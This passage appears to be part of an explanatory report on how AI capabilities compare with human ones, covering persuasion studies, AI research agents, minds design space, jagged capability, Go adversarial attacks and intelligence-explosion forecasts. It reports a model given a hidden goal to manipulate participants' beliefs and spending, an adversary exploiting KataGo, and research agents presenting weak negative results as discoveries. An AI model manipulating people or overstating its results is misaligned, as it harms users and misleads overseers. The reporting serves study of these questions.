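The prediction has not been refuted, because arguing about public policy doesn't ask anyone to act against their own interests. In a final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Those people did give up money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained why they wouldn't count charitable donations. All the conversations were also in writing, and a skilled canvasser may do much better face to face.

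The exact prediction is hard to test. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about health, finance and public policy. In nine studies with 10,101 people, the model changed some participants' beliefs and behavior, including in tasks where they had to commit money. But the researchers compared the model with information cards, not with human manipulators, so the results don't show whether it manipulates better than people do. They also point out that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. Evidence on whether AI can talk people into ruining themselves may therefore have to come from fraud cases.

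### Tasks that a computer can't grade

A computer can check at once whether a program has won a game of Go or whether a proof in Lean is valid. Developers can therefore let a system practice millions of times, or make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. No program can reliably determine whether a research question is worth asking or whether a surprising result deserves another month of work.

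Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure only the parts of that work that are easy to check.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The team took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could use the internet but couldn't look up the answer. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they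 would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But both papers failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as discoveries. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although none of their dozens of AI reviews had recommended acceptance.

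Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. But experts confident in their judgment would be unlikely to give a good paper scores this low. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a model from a different company, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

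Other AI-written papers have done better. One passed the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and the company Intology reported that another had been accepted into the main program of a large conference that year, with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues don't think such cases prove much, because a developer can submit many papers cheaply and announce only the successes.

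The experiment is fairly good evidence that a gap existed in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require at least two measurements of open-ended work, made the same way at different times. The agents ran mainly on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and the team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers.

The Riemann proof also makes the two kinds of task harder to separate. Lean could confirm that the finished proof was correct, but Alpöge and Claude couldn't use it to choose which approach to try. Persuasion is also hard to classify, because testing an argument's effect requires a person to read it, yet AI is already ahead of humans at it.

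Better evidence about open-ended work will arrive slowly. The Lean community checked 17 million lines of proof in a day, but an expert can take several days to review a single research paper properly, and only a few people know each question well enough to do it.

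## Must a machine's intelligence resemble ours?

Nothing in the definition of intelligence requires a machine to think as people do, and some machines clearly don't. Programs that play chess and Go have found strategies that nobody taught them, and have lost games to tricks that a beginner would notice. Language models learned from human writing and share many human habits and mistakes, but no person has their mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether learning from human writing limits these models to ideas that people already have.

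### The space of possible minds

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the space of possible minds, as Yampolskiy recounts in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). Sloman thought this space had many gaps, rather than a single line between minds and mindless things or a smooth scale from one to the other. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain the differences by how each mind works.

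In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a map of possible minds. All humans fit into one tiny dot. The region around the dot contains minds that may be much smarter than us but are still recognizably people, and a larger region around that contains minds those people might grow into. The rest of the map contains every other possible mind, including AI systems with nothing human about them.

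Human minds are alike for a biological reason. Once many genes depend on a particular gene, almost any change to it breaks something, so it tends to stay the same. Yudkowsky's example is ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria and has barely changed in two billion years. People also reproduce sexually, so the genes of any two parents have to work together in a child. Humans therefore all have the same basic brain parts. Engineers don't have these constraints and can start from scratch, so Yudkowsky thinks two AI systems could be less alike than a person and a petunia.

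Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives the example of a designer who faces a billion yes-or-no choices, which allow 2 to the power of a billion different minds. A single exception would refute a claim about all of them. Someone who says that every AI will try to preserve itself, or that no AI could ever deceive its makers, therefore has much more to prove than someone who says that some AI would do these things, since that person needs only one example.

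A huge number of possible minds need not differ much in how they think, though. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one with a favorite number, then a copy whose favorite number is one higher, and so on forever. All these minds would think in practically the same way. Some claims also hold for every design. For example, no mind that runs as a computer program can calculate the complexity *K* of every environment in the Legg-Hutter score, because no program can. Anyone who generalizes about all minds needs a reason of this kind, not just an inability to imagine an exception.

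### Abilities, methods and motives

A machine could differ from us in its abilities, methods or aims, and a difference in one doesn't require a difference in the others. A chess program and a world champion both aim to win, but the program plays better and examines far more positions. An undercover police officer can have the same skills as the rest of a gang, and plan a robbery in the same way, but have quite different aims. So neither bizarre mistakes nor friendly conversation is a reliable guide to whether a machine's aims are like ours.

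Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The thesis is plausible because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. A program that can find the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a casino, and getting better at finding routes doesn't make it prefer hospitals.

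The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple program can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent. An agent whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent if it succeeded.

Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. If they are right, a superintelligence might become good just by understanding enough. Bostrom replies that a machine could still plan superbly while lacking whatever kind of understanding makes people care about morality. This reply defends the thesis only as a claim about planning skill.

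The route-finding example also makes abilities and aims look easier to separate than they are in current systems. A user can change a route planner's destination without changing the rest of the program, but a language model has no separate setting for its aims. Training adjusts the same billions of weights to produce both the model's abilities and whatever aims it has. Some combinations may therefore be much easier to produce than others, and nothing in the orthogonality thesis indicates which.

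### Engineers don't pick minds at random

The main objection to the map is that its size is irrelevant. A grid of a thousand by a thousand pixels, each black or white, can form 2 to the power of a million pictures, and nearly all of them look like static. But a photograph of a street never looks like static, because the light comes from buildings and people. Similarly, companies train AI on human writing, which is full of human concepts, arguments and jokes, so the resulting systems may all land near the human dot, however large the map is.

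People who make this objection think training data matters more than design. The networks behind language models are built very differently from brains, but after training on human text they write much as people do. If data has such a strong effect, engineers could build something close to a human mind in many important ways without copying the brain.

One reply is that text records what people wrote, not how their brains produced it. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that humans and language models learn in entirely different ways. Children are curious, have bodies, try things out and care about what happens, whereas a language model starts by predicting the next word in a passage that somebody else chose. A program may be able to continue a thousand authors' sentences without being like any of them, just as an actor can play many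 characters convincingly without being like them.

Companies also depend less on human text than they used to. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often involve practice on artificial tasks with automatic rewards, have started to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or even more. A reward for the right answer does not train a model to reach that answer as a person would.

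DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human examples. In chess, it started with only the rules, played 44 million games against itself in four hours, and then beat Stockfish, the strongest traditional chess program (Crowder, 2018).

The objection is convincing for a model trained only to continue human text, but much weaker for AlphaZero. The leading systems of 2026 are somewhere between the two.

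### Moves that no human would play

In the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo used move 37 to place a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players conventionally believed that such a move gave the opponent too much territory, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned from human games what people tend to play, and it estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose this move. It played the move anyway and won the game.

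Move 37 is good evidence that a system can learn from people and still go beyond their habits. AlphaGo began by imitating human players, but it then practiced against itself and searched ahead during the game, and both could override what it had copied. The move is weaker evidence that the program thought in an alien way. Professionals soon understood and admired it, and great human players also make moves that surprise other people. Two games later, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had also rated at less than one in 10,000, and it won him his only game of the match.

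A more direct test is whether people can learn what a machine has learned. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind and her colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters. They looked for patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to a strategy and picked some that were new to human chess. They checked that each idea was teachable by first teaching it to a weaker network. They then gave four top grandmasters positions in which AlphaZero had used these ideas, showed them its moves, and tested them on new positions.

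The grandmasters solved more of the positions after the lessons, and their comments suggested that they partly understood what the program was doing. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and they may have improved partly through practice with this sort of puzzle. Still, the experiment suggests that AlphaZero used ideas that the best human players lacked, and that they could learn some of them. Kim accepts that this may not work as well in science, where researchers must also be able to explain to colleagues how they got the right answer.

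Go programs that play at a superhuman level can have strange weaknesses. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs in the world. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did nothing to save the stones until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer.

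A human player who could see that a small group was surrounded would see that a ring was surrounded too. KataGo handled small groups well but not rings, so what it had learned was not quite the human idea of being surrounded, even though the two agree in almost every normal game. In later work, the researchers tried three defenses, which stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

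### Jagged capability

Language models' abilities are similarly uneven, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. A person who can do university mathematics can nearly always do school mathematics, but an AI's success at one task is a much poorer guide to its success at a similar one.

Mitchell gives an example from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but some models subtracted the five. All the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added. They were much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the example shows a kind of mistake AI can make, but not how often it makes it now. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the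 underlying problem is harder to fix. He said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Some apparent gaps are faults in the tests. Researchers at Yale University and elsewhere examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, only 12 were real physics errors. The rest had causes such as ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and graders who rejected correct answers. One model's score on a test called CritPt rose from about 32% to 94.4% after the researchers removed the flawed questions. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the higher one covers only the 54 remaining problems and gives the model four attempts at each. Even so, the original 32% was a badly misleading sign of poor reasoning.

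Other gaps are harder to explain away. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature. It gave AI agents simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to discover the laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports the best of three attempts by each model. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, genetics or physics. The two models had different strengths and weaknesses, so there isn't a single "AI profile" to compare with the human one. Scores had risen a lot within six months, so the gaps of mid-2026 may not last.

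Calling a machine's abilities "jagged" also compares them with ours. Humans are far better at seeing than at arithmetic, but nobody calls this jagged, because everyone is uneven in the same way. A machine whose abilities were even by some other standard would still look jagged to us. The term is a useful practical warning, because employers and examiners are used to inferring one human skill from another. Mitchell points out that bar examiners, for example, assume the candidate hasn't memorized much of the internet.

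### Where machines resemble people

Experiments on human choice provide the best evidence that models behave like people. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training an ordinary language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They then tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data.

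The measure was the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. Centaur typically gave that choice about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and about 56% for the original language model. Part of human choice is random, so no model could reach 100%. Centaur's lead is modest, but a single model achieved it across a wide range of tasks, while the psychologists had needed a different model for each kind of task.

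A model can predict people's choices without thinking as they do. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur, a model that predicts such choices, could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Centaur seems to have learned what people tend to do in familiar experiments without acquiring the limits that make them do it.

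Researchers have also looked for resemblances inside the models. For example, they can test whether models and people treat the same things as similar. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked models which of three objects was the odd one out, and collected 4.7 million answers covering 1,854 everyday objects. They found that 66 features could account for most of the answers, and many made sense to people, such as being an animal or being food. The features also partly matched activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs, and found that a language model's internal representation of the photographs' captions predicted activity in the visual parts of these people's brains.

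Different AI systems also resemble one another. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models trained on images with models trained on text, and found that more capable models agreed more about which things are similar. They suggested that all such systems are converging on one accurate picture of the world. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest score between an image model and a language model was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues didn't know whether this meant weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

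Some of this resemblance comes from the problem being solved rather than from human training data. AlphaZero had no such data, yet researchers found information in its chess network corresponding to many human chess concepts, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. Any good player has to keep track of such things, so they would appear in almost any mind that mastered chess. Different minds may therefore be alike even without human data, but only in the concepts that the task demands.

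Models also share some human errors that have no such excuse. People often accept bad arguments with believable conclusions, such as "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since cats also need water. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models make the same mistake. Models have no obvious need to make it, so they probably learned it from people.

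Other biases are stronger in models than in people, or new. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, and the models showed this bias more strongly. In a second experiment with 474 people, most models, unlike people, also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. The biases seem to come mainly from the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. A model's likeness to people can therefore change after it has learned from their writing, and in ways its developers didn't choose.

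All this evidence is about abilities and methods. Developers train chatbots to sound helpful and considerate whatever else the training produces, so the evidence provides much less information about motives, which is a problem for anyone who designs safeguards.

### Could human concepts be a limit?

If learning from people makes a system resemble them, it might also hold the system back. Genewein and colleagues call this the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Such a system might be superhuman only because it was faster and remembered more.

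The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report. He argues that a computer only manipulates symbols, and that something has to connect those symbols to the physical world. Lerchner thinks this takes an agent that experiences the world, so computation alone can't discover a new basic concept. In his view, language models can use the concept of force because people extracted it from experience and wrote about it.

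The most doubtful step in Lerchner's argument is the claim that only an experiencing agent can connect symbols to the world. Networks trained on unlabeled photographs learn to distinguish kinds of objects, and AlphaZero formed ideas about chess that nobody had put into words. Lerchner could reply that people had already done the hard part by choosing the photographs or writing the rules of chess. People did supply these, but humans also inherit their eyes and ears from evolution, and we still credit humans with working out physics.

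Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers trained a modern model on as much text as today, but containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to reach general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, starting without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This is probably right, but no person could have done it either. Humanity took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, with many thousands of people making instruments and doing experiments. To show that machines lack something people have, the thought experiment would need to compare a civilization with a large group of machines that could also run experiments for a long time.

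The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains a more specific argument by Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at deduction, which works out what follows from given rules, and at induction, which finds patterns in data. He thinks they can also choose the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient's symptoms. But he argues that they can't invent a kind of explanation that nobody has written about.

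Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began working on it, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. The known exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to a hidden planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time, and could have just added a planet. Einstein instead started by imagining how it would feel to fall freely, and realized that a falling person would not feel their own weight. Zahavy concludes that such leaps require a sense of what it is like to have a body, or at least a simulated world to act in.

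*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies that bodies can't be the whole explanation. Max Planck's idea that energy comes in separate packets arose from a contradiction in the mathematics of existing theory, not from a bodily sensation. The paper also describes how Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations mostly by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. But Feynman already knew which equations he was looking for, and physicists developed quantum field theory only after Einstein had finished. Feynman's derivation shows that the leap wasn't logically necessary, but not that anyone could have avoided it in 1915.

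A small experiment suggests why it is hard to tell whether a model can recognize a conceptual leap. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Some pairs came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an invisible ether, and others were invented. The model was right 87% of the time when it could see the names, but 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised them. It seems to have remembered the history instead of judging the explanations. The experiment had only 60 trials in each condition and used a fairly small model, so a leading model might do much better. Still, the result is a good reason not to take a chatbot's explanation of why Einstein was right as evidence that it can recognize a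 conceptual leap.

If the barrier is real, it would slow AI down more than stop it. Genewein and colleagues think a large group of human-level systems might greatly surpass people even if no single system could. Engineers might also overcome the barrier by letting systems learn directly from cameras and other sensors and test their ideas in the real world, though progress would then have to wait for experiments.

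### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). He would count success as proof of human-level AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that current systems don't generate scientific hypotheses of that caliber (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026).

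*Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* recounts Elon Musk's objection that the Einstein test sets the bar for superintelligence, because Einstein was such an exception among humans. Musk has a point, since nearly everyone alive in 1911 would have failed. A machine's failure therefore wouldn't show that it was below human level.

The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had his idea about falling in 1907 and published it that year, and by 1911 he had used it to argue that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry he would need. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with the idea that Zahavy considers the hard part. It would still have to infer that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations, which took Einstein several years of mistakes. But a 1906 cutoff would better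 test the abstraction barrier.

Running the test is difficult because there isn't much old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, while leading modern models are trained on many trillions. The text also has to come from scans of old books and newspapers. The most advanced software for reading scans can insert modern facts, so Talkie's developers used an older kind. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't solve the problem, because its training on later events can still affect its answers.

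The resulting models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that even the largest historical models correctly recalled only a modest fraction of events from before their own cutoff dates. On one set of science questions, its model, TypewriterLM, did about as well as GPT-2 XL, from 2019. If such a system failed to discover relativity, nobody could tell whether the cause was an abstraction barrier or too little training text. A success would be far more informative, provided no later physics had leaked into the training data.

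Invented worlds like ARIA's avoid the shortage of old text, because a leading model can't have read about laws that someone has just made up. But ARIA keeps its laws secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge whether discovering any of them took a new concept or just a new combination of familiar ones.

### What do the new proofs show?

AI has now proved results that mathematicians had sought for generations, which raises the question of whether the barrier has already fallen. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. Predicting the shape of a protein is a new solution, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were new laws, and calculus was a new framework because it gave people a language for problems they could not have stated before. The paper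 lists AI discoveries of the first two types but has a question mark for frameworks.

Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI has been moving in the wrong direction. Early programs searched data for explicit equations. More recent systems, such as DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, predict extremely well without producing an equation a person could read. They compare these systems to Mayan astronomers, who could forecast eclipses without knowing about gravity. They blame researchers' incentives for the shift and don't claim that AI can only work this way.

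By this standard, the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis are new solutions to problems that people had stated long before. They don't show that a machine can decide which questions are worth asking. But even if every concept in the Riemann proof were familiar, mathematicians had failed to combine them in 167 years. An abstraction barrier would still leave plenty of room for machines to surpass people at problems that people have already posed.

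In mathematics, it isn't even clear what the barrier would be. Mathematicians define each new concept in terms of older ones, and a proof in Lean has to trace everything back to a few axioms. In that sense every mathematical concept is a recombination of earlier ones, including those that changed the field. A concept is important when it simplifies many problems at once. So if mathematicians started using a definition from an AI's proof to solve unrelated problems, that would be one sign that the AI had formed an important new concept. This could take years to become clear, as it often does with human ideas.

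Physics is a better place to look for a barrier, because new concepts there must also match the world. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a paper on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran had worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the approach gives finite answers to calculations that normally produce infinities, but it covers only space without matter. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory holds up, it will be hard to say how much of the central idea came from the model.

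Shalyt and colleagues raise the stranger possibility that AI might develop new mathematics that it could share with other AI systems but not explain to people. We might then fail to recognize a great discovery. They suggest looking for theories that explain more of the evidence with a simpler structure, since researchers could measure both without fully understanding the theory. Physicists could also test a theory's predictions, as they do with human theories.

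## How far and how fast could the gap grow?

Even if machines could far surpass people, that might take five years or five hundred. To predict when, forecasters have to estimate how quickly the inputs to AI, mainly computing power and research, will grow and how much each increase will improve AI's abilities. The inputs have grown steadily enough to project a few years ahead. The improvement in abilities is much less certain, partly because AI now contributes to its own development. In 2026 it was clearly speeding up AI research, though probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

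### Ten billion times in ten years?

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new training method needs only a third of the computing power to produce an equally good model, developers can do with their existing chips what used to take three times as many. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute grows by combining three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient:

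1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. If all three trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰. For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

However, spending is very unlikely to grow for that long. If it started at $100 billion a year and multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach nearly $1,000 trillion a year after a decade, several times what the whole world economy produces. Investors would have to stop well before then, unless AI had made the economy far larger.

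If investment stopped growing today, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 4, which multiplies effective compute by about a million in ten years. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Almost anyone could then afford an effort like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even if nobody had built a more capable model. If investment kept growing for five years and then levelled off, effective compute would instead multiply by about 100 million in ten years.

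The figure for algorithms is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5 times a year, for the early training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. With the other two trends unchanged, the lower figure gives a ten-year factor of about 30 million and the higher one about 5 quadrillion. The estimates measure somewhat different things, but they show how much a modest disagreement about the yearly rate grows over ten years.

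The three trends may also depend on each other. Some improvements in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. If companies stopped building bigger computers, they might also get less out of new algorithms, so even the factor of a million could be too high.

### What does the extra computing power buy?

A system with a million times the effective compute would be less than a million times as intelligent. Toby Ord told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error in AI systems takes about a million times as much computing power. Companies have managed this once. If computing power grew tenfold each year, each further halving would take six years.

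That seemingly poor return is a weak guide to what the systems can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, is a more direct measure. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. One year of growth in effective compute at the recent pace therefore adds roughly the difference between those two models.

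Nobody knows what the next 15 points would bring, because the index has no natural unit. They could make a system slightly better at everything, or let it do a whole job unaided.

### Can improvement feed on itself?

The forecasts above treat progress in algorithms as a steady trend, but that might change if AI took over the research. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, as in Good's intelligence explosion. For example, a model might write better training software for its successor or produce better data for it to learn from.

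Bostrom's 2014 book describes the process with a simple relation, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving an AI system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. As the system gets better at AI research, it adds to the optimization power. But if it has already made the easy improvements, recalcitrance rises too.

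Suppose AI does all the research, so that optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*. We can then write the rate of improvement as

d*I*/d*t* = *I*ʳ

where the exponent *r* depends on recalcitrance. If improvements get harder as the system gets smarter, *r* is below 1. If they stay equally hard, *r* is 1, and if they get easier, *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens to a system that starts at *I* = 1. One unit of time is how long it would take to double if it kept up its starting pace.

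| | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 1.9 | *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | About 22,000 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | Infinite since *t* = 2 |

With *r* = 0.5, the system still improves 36-fold, though further improvements are by then six times as hard. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential. With *r* = 1.5, the system passes every finite level before *t* = 2. In Bostrom's best-known example, where *r* = 2, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

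At *t* = 0.5, the three systems are almost level, so someone measuring AI progress early on would find it very hard to tell which of the three paths it was on.

Physical limits would eventually stop any real system from becoming infinitely intelligent, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes one will. Ord also points out that the equation describes continuous improvement, whereas AI improves in steps, because researchers must design and train a model before it can help with the next one. If we apply the rule for *r* = 1.5 once per unit of time, the system reaches 4.8 at *t* = 2, when the continuous version is infinite, and about 740 at *t* = 5.

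Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each step takes shrinks toward zero fast enough. This seems unlikely, since one training run can take three months or more, as Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But going from 1 to 740 in five steps would be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

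### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI could get close to human intelligence, but he gives five reasons for doubting that self-improving systems would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

He first argues that growth this fast would be extraordinary, so claiming it will happen requires extraordinary evidence. A few years of rapid progress are not enough, because fast growth often slows down. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth that predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

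He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for decades only because companies kept putting more people and money into research. By 2014, keeping up the pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Drug companies have done even worse. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, they produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

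Bottlenecks could also slow progress. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did nine-tenths of the work of building a new model instantly, the whole job would be only ten times faster. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, chips overheat if they use too much power, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These physical constraints take time to get around, even though the final limits set by physics are still far off.

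Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

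The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should say which scale they mean.

Thorstad then considers the two best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. One comes from Chalmers, who argues that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns would stay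 high. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many people more intelligent than Turing never designed a computer.

Bostrom's assumption that improvements get easier comes from Moore's law. He supposes that AI capability doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. If so, each doubling adds twice as much as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) must be falling. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, and transistor counts don't measure intelligence. Bostrom also describes several ways AI might improve quickly, such as reading the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds some plausible but sees no reason to think they would sustain growth over many rounds.

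These criticisms are persuasive against the particular arguments that Chalmers and Bostrom gave, but less persuasive as evidence that the gap will stay small. In the table above, a system reaches 36 times its starting level without an explosion, even though each improvement is harder than the last.

### Can more researchers make up for harder problems?

Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder, but they doubt that this would slow AI as much as it slows people. The chip industry needed four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold, because people take years to train. A company with an AI researcher as good as a human one could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work. If it had no computers to spare, it could run the extra copies in about 15 months if its effective compute grew tenfold a year, or in about two years if investment didn't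 grow.

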